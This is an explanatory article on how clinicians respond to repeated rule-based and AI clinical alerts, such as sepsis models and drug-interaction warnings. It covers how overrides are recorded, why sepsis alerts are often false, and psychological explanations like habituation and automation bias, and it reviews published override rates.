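# Clinicians' responses to repeated AI and computer alerts, and what overridden alerts show

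## What a clinical alert is and how responses to it are recorded

A clinical alert is a message that hospital or clinic software shows a clinician, without being asked, about a possible risk or omission. It may concern two drugs that interact, a dose too high for a patient's kidneys, or a patient who may be developing sepsis, life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. The software that produces alerts, called clinical decision support, is usually part of the electronic health record, the program in which clinicians read charts, write notes and order drugs and tests. Clinicians override the great majority of warnings about their orders, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety website. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term researchers use for several different things. But an override recorded in the database could mean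 that the clinician read the alert and disagreed, or that they closed it unread. The record of an accepted alert is just as ambiguous.

### From trigger to log entry

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, traced how primary care doctors responded to an alert about patients with both chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Some of the doctors at 15 US clinics had the alert for a year from February 2021. It was rule-based, meaning that it fired when fixed conditions were met. The patient's laboratory values had to indicate kidney disease, and their systolic blood pressure had to be above 140 both at the current visit and at least once in the two years before it.

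Opening the chart of a patient who met the condition brought up a window with the reason for the alert, some relevant clinical details and links to guidelines. The window also had ready-to-send orders for a drug and a basic blood test, both ticked in advance, and for an optional electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. If the patient took neither of the two standard types of blood pressure drug for kidney disease, the suggested drug was 5 mg of lisinopril, or 50 mg of losartan if the chart showed an allergy to lisinopril's class.

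The doctor had to respond to the alert before doing anything else. Clicking "accept" moved the ticked orders into a shopping cart, where the doctor could sign, hold or cancel them. Choosing "remind me next visit" deferred the alert. To override it, the doctor had to pick a reason from a list, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will discuss with patient", and could add a comment.

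The clinics used Epic, a widely used commercial health record, which wrote these steps to its data warehouse. Of 1,243 firings, doctors overrode 742 and deferred 182. Drug orders placed through the alert were labeled "from BPA" (for "best practice advisory", Epic's name for this kind of alert), and matching orders that doctors placed elsewhere had a different label. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) list the main fields they drew from a similar Epic log: identifiers for the alert and for each firing, the times of firing and response, the trigger, the action, the override reason and any signed orders. None of these fields records whether anyone read the alert's text.

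The comments and charts in the kidney study show that log entries don't always match what happened. Some doctors who overrode the alert typed "done" or "already discussed", so the log records overrides by doctors who agreed with the advice. In four other cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about losartan, a drug the patient had never taken, and the doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding at the last visit. The log records this case as an order signed from the alert.

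### Rules, risk scores and language models

A doctor who doubts a rule-based alert can check whether the rule applies by looking up the patient's blood pressure and laboratory values. AI alerts instead come from a statistical prediction model or a large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

Prediction models are common in sepsis care. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at three Massachusetts hospitals. The model combines 66 inputs into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks a threshold, and an alert follows when the score rises above it. The threshold needed to catch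 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. Clinicians may not see an alert even after the score crosses the threshold. At the two emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which used the first version of the model, the alert appeared only if a clinician viewed the chart after the score had reached 6.

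OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health whose alerts come from a language model. At key points in a visit, the software sends the clinician's notes, without patient identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a green, yellow or red response. In one visit, the clinician had recorded bacterial tonsillitis as the only diagnosis, although the blood count showed low haemoglobin and small red cells. The response flagged the unaddressed anaemia and recommended looking for its cause, possibly with iron studies. The final note included iron deficiency anaemia. The alert's text was specific to that patient's notes, whereas a rule-based alert usually repeats a standard message.

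The colours at Penda also distinguish interruptive alerts from passive ones. A red response is interruptive and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view before going on. A yellow response is passive and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can ignore. Any of the three kinds of alert can take either form, and Chen and colleagues' smoking alerts came in both. The form largely determines what the log can record, because clinicians may not respond to a passive alert. *A Mixed-Method Case Study to Evaluate Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* describes a cancer-symptom project in which a passive alert offered the choices "Action taken" and "No action taken", but clinicians could leave it without choosing.

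### Overrides, acceptances and seconds on screen

An override is a recorded response in which the clinician dismisses an alert or proceeds against it. An acceptance is a recorded response that matches what the alert advised, whatever the clinician's reason. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of alerts shown. Researchers apply these definitions differently. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a review of 22 systematic reviews of alerts, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) allowed an override to include no response at all. Under that definition, a pop-up that a doctor read and rejected and a notification that nobody opened can both count as overrides.

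Acceptance is at least as ambiguous. In the kidney study, doctors put the suggested blood test into the cart in 28.2% of firings but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of firings led to a signed test. Either 28.2% or 9% could be reported as the acceptance rate. The figures varied more for smoking alerts at seven cancer clinics. When one alert reminded staff to ask about tobacco use, they clicked to confirm that they had asked in 55% of visits, but the answers were in the record in only 32%. A second alert prompted clinicians to discuss quitting. They responded without postponing it in 87% of visits, discussed treatment in 60%, and ordered a referral to the cessation clinic in 2%. Few of the patients were ready to quit, so the low referral figure doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians ignored the advice.

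Some researchers now separate these steps from the start. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a test of a machine-learning alert about opioid overdose. The test includes a separate count of orders for naloxone (the drug that reverses an overdose) that a doctor selects through the alert but does not sign.

Software labels can also be misleading. In the smoking study, Epic recorded "acknowledge/override warning" both when staff completed the screening and when they postponed it. An analyst would have needed the override reason, stored in a separate field, to count the two separately.

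Other buttons fit neither category. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis alert sent to nurses in two emergency departments. More than half of the responses were "Will Notify MD Immediately". Nurses could also choose "No Infection Suspected" or indicate that treatment or tests were already under way, and they closed 5.9% of the alerts without answering. A nurse who reports that treatment has already started agrees with the alert, but the alert may not have changed the patient's care.

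When the software doesn't ask for a response, researchers have to infer one from the orders. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* uses typical rules, under which a doctor has overridden a dose alert if the dose stays the same, and an interaction alert if both drugs are still ordered. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, found that this approach can miss overrides. At an emergency department in Seoul, doctors often withdrew an order after a passive alert and then placed the same order again. The team therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The log had marked 200 of the 382 alerts in their sample as overridden, but after reviewing the patients' charts, the team counted 355. The sample came from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so the resulting 93%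 override rate doesn't represent the department as a whole, but the increase in the count comes from the new definition and the chart review.

Studies also differ in the denominator they use. The smoking reminder fired 2.7 times for each time that staff completed it, partly because a postponed alert came back after ten minutes, so a rate per visit would differ widely from a rate per firing. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* merges successive alerts for the same patient, drug and doctor into a single order, so five such dismissals in a row count as one.

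Timestamps provide another kind of evidence, dwell time, which is the time between an alert's appearance and the clinician's response. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced the measure with 25,965 drug-interaction alerts and found a median of 8 seconds. The longest dwell time was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes, and the clinician probably did not spend all of it reading. For that reason, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, left out dwell times over ten minutes when they timed 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. They also left out drug-interaction alerts, the most studied kind, because they could not time them accurately.

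Clinicians at Duke closed 67% of the alerts for hospital inpatients in under three seconds. That limits how much of the text they can have read, although someone who has seen the same alert many times may need only a glance to recognise it. Clinicians accepted inpatient alerts in a median of 2.2 seconds, no slower than the 2.5 seconds they took to cancel or close them. If a fast response is a sign of inattention, that applies to acceptances as much as to overrides.

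For passive alerts, researchers can look at what the clinician did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* follows 616 passive alerts that primary care doctors had opened. In 34% of cases the doctor went straight to that patient's record. The share was higher when the alert recommended a drug or a test than when it only gave information.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

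An override is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often the alert was right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the alert fires, and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the alert does not fire. A clinician who has just received an alert needs a different measure, the positive predictive value, to judge how likely the patient is to have the condition. It is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

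If 2% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% fires for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis. It also wrongly fires for 10% of the other 980, or 98 patients.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%. On a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, the same alert would produce 80 true and 90 false alerts, and the value would rise to 47%. In the original example, a clinician who examined every patient and never made a mistake would still override 98 of the 114 alerts, an override rate of 86%.

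These numbers are close to real ones. Tuttle and colleagues found that 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, version 2 of the Epic model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found positive predictive values between 13% and 26% at their four health systems.

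Both sets of figures count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score four times an hour. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The rate clinicians see in practice lies somewhere between the per-stay and hourly figures, because many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. Muting reduces the number of alerts, but an early false alarm can then block a later alert that would have come in time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the model's ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones dropped almost to chance.

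### How far findings on rule-based alerts apply to AI

Most research on overrides concerns rule-based alerts. According to PSNet, much of the literature covers warnings about drug interactions and doses, with less on other kinds of alerts. The findings from this research may well hold for AI alerts, which reach the same busy clinicians through similar windows and buttons, but there are reasons for caution.

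A rule-based drug interaction alert is based on the fact that both drugs are on the order, even if harm to the patient is uncertain. A sepsis alert is based on an estimate, and clinicians are often right to override it after looking at the patient. It is also harder to check, because no one can recalculate a score from 66 inputs at the bedside. An alert from a language model includes written reasons, but the clinician has to compare them with the chart each time and cannot learn the alert's meaning once, as with a standard drug warning.

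A repeated drug warning usually has the same message as the first, but a sepsis score changes as new data arrive. A second sepsis alert may mean that the patient is getting worse, or only that the score has moved slightly around the threshold. In either case, the log can show two identical overrides.

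## Explanations of why repeated alerts are ignored or followed without checking

A doctor who closes the same alert for the tenth time may no longer notice it, may have learned that it is usually wrong, may have too many other alerts to deal with, or may be clicking out of habit. A doctor who accepts the alert may have checked it just as little, a tendency known as automation bias. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, and the alert log may not show which ones apply. But the explanations predict different responses to a change in the alert's appearance, accuracy or timing.

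In most of the experiments behind these explanations, students responded to computer security warnings or to alarms in a simulated factory, not to clinical alerts. The results show how each mechanism works, but not how common it is among clinicians.

### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus caused by its repetition. It is a very simple form of learning, and biologists have found it even in single-celled organisms. Thompson and Spencer published nine criteria for it in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. Rankin, in *Habituation revisited* (2009), updated the list with other researchers in the field and added a tenth, on long-term effects. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, give a short version of the revised list, which amounts to the following:

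1. Repeating a stimulus weakens the response until it levels off.
2. The response recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while.
3. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline becomes faster or deeper.
4. More frequent repetition also makes the decline faster or deeper, and speeds up recovery.
5. Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and very strong ones may not lose it at all.
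6. Repetition can still have an effect after the response has levelled off, for example by delaying recovery.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus.
8. A different stimulus can restore the response to the original one (dishabituation).
9. Dishabituation itself weakens with repetition.
10. Some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

Because the decline is partly specific to the repeated stimulus, a changed stimulus should bring back some of the response. This helps to distinguish habituation from tiredness, since a tired person would respond less to everything. In their original description, Thompson and Spencer emphasised that habituation also spreads to other stimuli, so a doctor who has stopped noticing one drug warning may overlook a new one in the same kind of window. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe evidence that habituation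 is sometimes limited to the context in which it developed.

The most direct evidence about on-screen warnings comes from computer security. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. That experiment did not follow people from day to day, so for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom.

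Brain activity in visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen, from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. Participants had to rate how serious each image was, and they did so 99.8% of the time. They kept responding while looking less, so a response does not show how closely someone has read a warning. But fewer eye movements don't prove carelessness, because a familiar image takes less effort to recognise.

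In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as the ability to delete their photos, and had tested them on the rule. Students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday. The share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always had the same design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

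Habituation may not explain the whole decline. None of the apps did any harm, so the students may also have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. But that would apply equally to both groups, so it cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between them. A day or more without warnings also raised the chance of a refusal, as habituation predicts, although the estimate was imprecise.

Students in the group with the fixed design missed risky permissions more often over time, even though the list of permissions changed from app to app. Alerts from a language model also show new text each time in a familiar window. The new text may not be enough to prevent habituation, although the students were not reading medical advice about a patient in front of them.

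### Learned unreliability and the "cry wolf" effect

People may also ignore an alarm because they have learned that it is usually false. This judgement can be sound. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most of the alarms turn out to be false.

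Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

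Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if a missed problem and a needless response are equally bad. When 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores all of them makes the right decision 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). In medicine, the two errors are rarely equally bad. If missing a case is ten times as bad as a needless check, responding to every alert is worthwhile as long as more than 1 in 11 (about 9%) are true. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the share of the sepsis model's alerts that were true was above that level when measured per hospital stay but below it when measured hour by hour.

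Later experiments found less probability matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, and the students knew the figure from practice and from a written summary. In the first of four experiments, they had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly all. A hospital's average override rate could conceal similar differences between clinicians.

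In the second experiment, students could check each alarm against the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them. They also made more correct decisions about these alarms than about the more accurate ones, which they checked less often. Clinicians can usually check an alert too, by examining the patient or reading the chart.

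Alarm systems can miss problems as well as raise false alarms. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested separating compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (not acting when it is silent). A nurse who examines a patient because of a sepsis alert is complying with it, while one who doesn't look for sepsis because no alert has appeared is relying on the alert system. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). The simplest version is that false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance. According to Manzey and colleagues, some studies support this, but others have found that false alarms reduce both.

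People do not always adjust their responses to a warning's accuracy. Students in Meyer's 2001 experiment only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. If clinicians also responded the same way when they knew that an alert had become more accurate, then past experience of its unreliability could not be the main reason they override it.

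### Cognitive overload

Cognitive overload means having more information to deal with than time or mental capacity allows. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with desensitisation, a steady decline in response to an alert after people first notice it. If overload is the cause, a clinician's response should depend on how much they have to handle at that moment. The same doctor would be less likely to respond to an alert that arrives with five others, even if it is new, and would respond normally again once the load falls.

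Repeated alerts make it hard to tell overload from habituation. Ancker and colleagues counted repeated alerts about the same patient as a source of overload, because such alerts seldom contain anything new and still take effort to dismiss. But habituation also predicts that doctors will respond less to repeats, so a finding that they accept fewer repeated alerts fits both explanations. A clearer test would vary the number of other alerts while keeping each doctor's past exposure constant, or follow a newly introduced alert over time, as researchers have done with clinical logs.

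Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment, which is closer to the first kind of test, repeated the second experiment with an additional task. Students now ignored most alarms when 10% were true and followed most without checking when 70% were true, whereas in the second experiment they had usually checked in both situations. In this setting, the additional task discouraged checking much more than making each check slower did. When the third experiment nearly doubled the time needed for a check, to about 14 seconds, only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

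*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review of 60 articles, found that a higher frequency of medication alerts was associated with more acceptance in some studies and less in others.

### Habit

A habit is a learned action that has become an automatic response to a cue. Vance and colleagues place habituation and habit at opposite ends of the process by which people respond to warnings, with habituation weakening attention to the warning and habit affecting what the person does next. A doctor could notice a familiar alert window and still click "dismiss" immediately out of habit.

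Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, used a formula for habit strength to study a reminder about urinary catheters at a hospital in Singapore. The reminder was rule-based. Habit strength, *H*, starts at 0 and changes after each response:

*H*(new) = *H*(old) + α × (*a* − *H*(old))

The variable *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* to 0.65. A single response other than a dismissal then lowers it only to 0.59, so in this model one careful reading does little to undo a long run of dismissals.

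The formula is a running average of the doctor's past responses, with more weight on recent ones. It is an imperfect measure of habit because a doctor who reads every alert and keeps finding that the patient still needs the catheter gets the same score as one who clicks without reading.

A better test would be to make the alert more accurate without changing its appearance, and to tell clinicians about the improvement. Clinicians who had dismissed the alert because it was usually wrong should then start to respond, while those acting out of habit should keep dismissing it for some time. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

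Some findings that researchers have attributed to habituation could also be explained by habit. In their review of earlier work, Vance and colleagues describe a security warning that randomly repositioned its buttons. In risky situations, users ignored it less often than they did conventional warnings. The changing layout may have renewed their attention, or it may have interrupted a practised click.

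### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a computer's advice, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, without adequate checking. People who dismiss alerts out of habit also don't check, but they reject the computer's advice instead of accepting it. In Meyer's terms, automation bias can be compliance with a false alarm or reliance on a system that stayed silent when it should have given an alert.

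Manzey and colleagues found that students sometimes accepted both alarms and "all clear" signals without checking. In the third experiment, half of the 12 students whose alarms were 90% accurate followed nearly every alarm without checking, although they could have checked. No student whose alarms were 10% accurate did so. In the second experiment, students never checked the "all clear" signal when it was right 98% of the time, and checked about 40% of these signals when they were right 93% of the time. With the additional task in the fourth experiment, students checked only about 9% of the signals that were right 93% of the time.

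Some of this behavior may not be bias. Following an alarm without checking is often sensible if the alarm is right nine times out of ten, especially when each check takes time from other work. It becomes a problem when the occasional error does more harm than the time lost to checking would. The strongest evidence of automation bias is therefore a mistake that someone makes after wrong advice and would not have made without it. Researchers look for such mistakes by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

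### Predictions compared

The predictions below assume that only one mechanism is at work.

| Explanation | New appearance | Better accuracy | Fewer other alerts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly returns | Little effect if the alert looks the same | Some effect if the other alerts look similar | No recovery after a break or a change in appearance |
| Learned unreliability | Little lasting effect | Response rises once clinicians learn of the improvement | Little effect | Response does not vary with known accuracy |
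| Cognitive overload | Little effect | Little effect if the number of alerts stays the same | Response rises immediately | Response is no lower when many alerts arrive together |
| Habit | Interrupts the usual click | Dismissals continue at first | Little effect | Dismissals stop as soon as clinicians learn of better accuracy |
| Automation bias | Little effect | Less checking | More checking | Wrong advice causes no additional mistakes |

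### Why the remedies differ

The right way to get clinicians to take alerts more seriously depends on why they ignore them. Ancker and colleagues point out that hospitals could address overload by cutting uninformative alerts or reducing workload, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or making them look new. A new design could also help if the cause is habit. But if clinicians ignore an alert because it is usually wrong, a red background will only draw their attention to another false alarm, and they may soon learn to ignore the new version.

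If AI alerts become more accurate, clinicians may ignore them less but also catch fewer of their errors. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students checked accurate alarms less often, so they were more likely to act on the remaining false ones. Raising a sepsis model's alert threshold also makes the model miss more patients, so clinicians can rely less on the absence of an alert.

Forced checking is meant to reduce automation bias. For example, the software could require a doctor to open the relevant test results before accepting a suggested order. But checking takes time. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 61 orders in their other task, compared with 75 for students in the first experiment, who could not. In a busy clinic, compulsory checks on every alert could add to the overload that makes people skip checks.

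The effect of cutting the number of alerts is easy to overstate, because the acceptance rate can rise even if doctors are no more attentive. Suppose doctors accept 20 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 that no one accepted. The acceptance rate doubles from 2% to 4% without any change in how doctors respond to the rest. One hospital study in the 2022 review reported a similar increase, from 2.1% to 3.9%, after the hospital suppressed drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. To find out whether the doctors had become more attentive, researchers would need to compare their responses to the alerts that remained, before and after the change.

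## How often alerts are overridden

Clinicians override most of the warnings they receive about drug orders. Published override rates usually fall between half and nearly all of the alerts shown, and they vary at least partly because the alerts differ and researchers count overrides differently. Almost all of these rates are for rule-based alerts, so they are a poor guide to AI alerts, although rates for AI alerts will vary for the same reasons.

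### The 49–96% range

The most quoted figure is that clinicians override 49–96% of alerts. It comes from a 2006 literature review by Heleen van der Sijs and three colleagues, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). They searched for English-language research from 1980 to 2004 on drug safety alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing, and found 17 publications, nine of which gave override rates.

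The range does not run from the best hospital to the worst. Several of the nine studies reported separate rates for different types or severities of alert, and the two ends of the range come from these subgroups. Some of the rates in the review's table were below 49%:

| Alerts | Setting | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Definite drug allergy | Boston teaching hospital | 49%, rising to 73% over five years |
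| Seven life-threatening interactions | Boston teaching hospital | 57% |
| Critical interactions | Seattle teaching hospital | 88% |
| Medium-severity interactions | Boston primary care | 96% |
| Serious overdose | Birmingham teaching hospital | 27% |
| Interactions | Montreal primary care | 35% |
| Contraindications | Montreal primary care | 43% |

The review mentions the overdose alerts as an exception to the range. It discounts the two Montreal figures because that system had a separate "toxicity" category, which also included interactions and contraindications and had an override rate of 84%.

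Later papers often quote the range without these details. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) credits the range to a different study and applies it to drug-interaction alerts alone, although the 49% figure comes from allergy alerts. Other papers apply the range to clinical alerts in general, but none of the nine studies measured responses to sepsis warnings or screening reminders.

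### Counts of drug-interaction alerts

A 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). That interval is for the average across studies, not the rate at any one hospital, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Only five studies looked at clinical outcomes, so researchers know far more about how often clinicians override these alerts than about what happens to the patients.

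Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). In a much larger study, reported by the trade publication McKnight's, nearly 3,000 doctors in three US states overrode more than 90% of almost 235,000 drug interaction alerts and 77% of allergy alerts over nine months of 2006.

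The override rate was much lower in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) counted 24,849 interaction alerts over three years and found that clinicians accepted 40% of them.

These counts all come from software records. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), researchers instead watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts of various kinds, with a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

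### Why the rates differ

Override rates differ somewhat by type of alert, but they also vary widely within each type. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46–95% for allergy alerts, 56–96% for interaction alerts, 82–97% for dose alerts and 2–87% for alerts about prescribing to older patients.

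Override rates vary within an alert type partly because each type includes alerts of very different value. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug-allergy alerts. Many of those alerts concerned reactions that were not life-threatening, or drugs that only probably matched the recorded allergy.

A single common alert can also largely determine a hospital's override rate. In research by Edrees and colleagues, described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, clinicians overrode 87.3% of the most severe interaction alerts. More than half of the alerts were about combining the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and clinicians overrode 96.5% of those. If both figures cover the same set of alerts, the override rate for all the others was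 at most about 78%.

Doctors override severe alerts less often than minor ones in some places but not in others. At the Birmingham hospital in the 2006 review, they overrode 27% of alerts for serious overdoses and 53% for lesser ones. In Boston primary care, they overrode 89% of alerts for high-severity interactions, 96% for medium and 85% for low. Hospitals also grade severity differently, so a "high" alert in one system may be "medium" in another. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the alert text at a Dutch hospital, doctors overrode more alerts, perhaps because they could now see which ones were minor.

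It is hard to tell whether override rates differ because of the setting or because of the alert rules. The Harvard-linked practices had a 60% override rate, but they had already screened out many clinically unimportant warnings, which may explain the rate better than the primary care setting does. In the earlier study of Boston primary care, doctors overrode 94% of interaction and allergy alerts.

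An alert may also reach someone who doesn't consider it part of their job. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines a Mayo Clinic alert about patients who were not under the right isolation precautions for their infection. The alert was originally for infection-control staff, but the hospital later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19, and most of them came from one site. The alert's logic had not changed. Bedside nurses at that site, many of them new to the role, thought checking isolation precautions was infection control's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff.

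The override rate also depends on whether an alert blocks the clinician's work. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that before a programme to reduce alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians accepted 9.1% of interruptive alerts but only 1.5% of all alerts, most of which were passive. If every alert that clinicians did not accept counts as an override, the hospital's override rate was 91% for interruptive alerts and 98.5% for all alerts. Some systems give clinicians nothing to dismiss. In the one that *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes, a message appears under the prescription as the doctor types and disappears if the doctor changes the order as advised.

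### Clicks, charts and stated intentions

The override rate for the same set of alerts depends on where researchers look for a response. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a review of 39 articles, compares two methods. Researchers either count only clicks on the buttons inside the alert, or also check the patient's chart for changes the doctor made later, such as a lower dose. Three studies used both methods, and their acceptance rates rose from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66% and from 18% to 47% when they included later changes. In the third study, the override rate was therefore 82% based on clicks alone and 53% with later changes included.

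Neither method is clearly right. Counting clicks misses the doctor who closes an alert and then corrects the order. Searching the chart picks up that correction, but also changes the doctor would have made without the alert.

The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts also complicate the count. In Medina, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27.1%. Both describe doing what the alert advised. If these responses counted as acceptances, the hospital's override rate would fall from 92% to about 37%. But a stated intention is weak evidence of action. Hussain and colleagues excluded such responses from their definition of acceptance because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases in which the prescriber promised it.

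Changing an order after an alert may not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers 123,914 prescriptions that a hospital's review system flagged. Doctors revised 41% of them, but only 69% of the revised prescriptions counted as successful interceptions. So did 8% of the prescriptions that doctors left unchanged.

### Using counts to choose which alerts to remove

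Override counts are most useful for measuring the burden of alerts and finding out which ones cause it. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* (Zhao, Schneider and Decker, 2026) reports that 73 pharmacists at Johns Hopkins Care at Home overrode 93,010 alerts in three months of 2024, or about 1,270 each. This gives a good idea of the workload, even without the total number of alerts needed to calculate an override rate.

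A few alerts often cause much of the burden. Al Wahsh and colleagues examined 3.7 million interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies. The hospital had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

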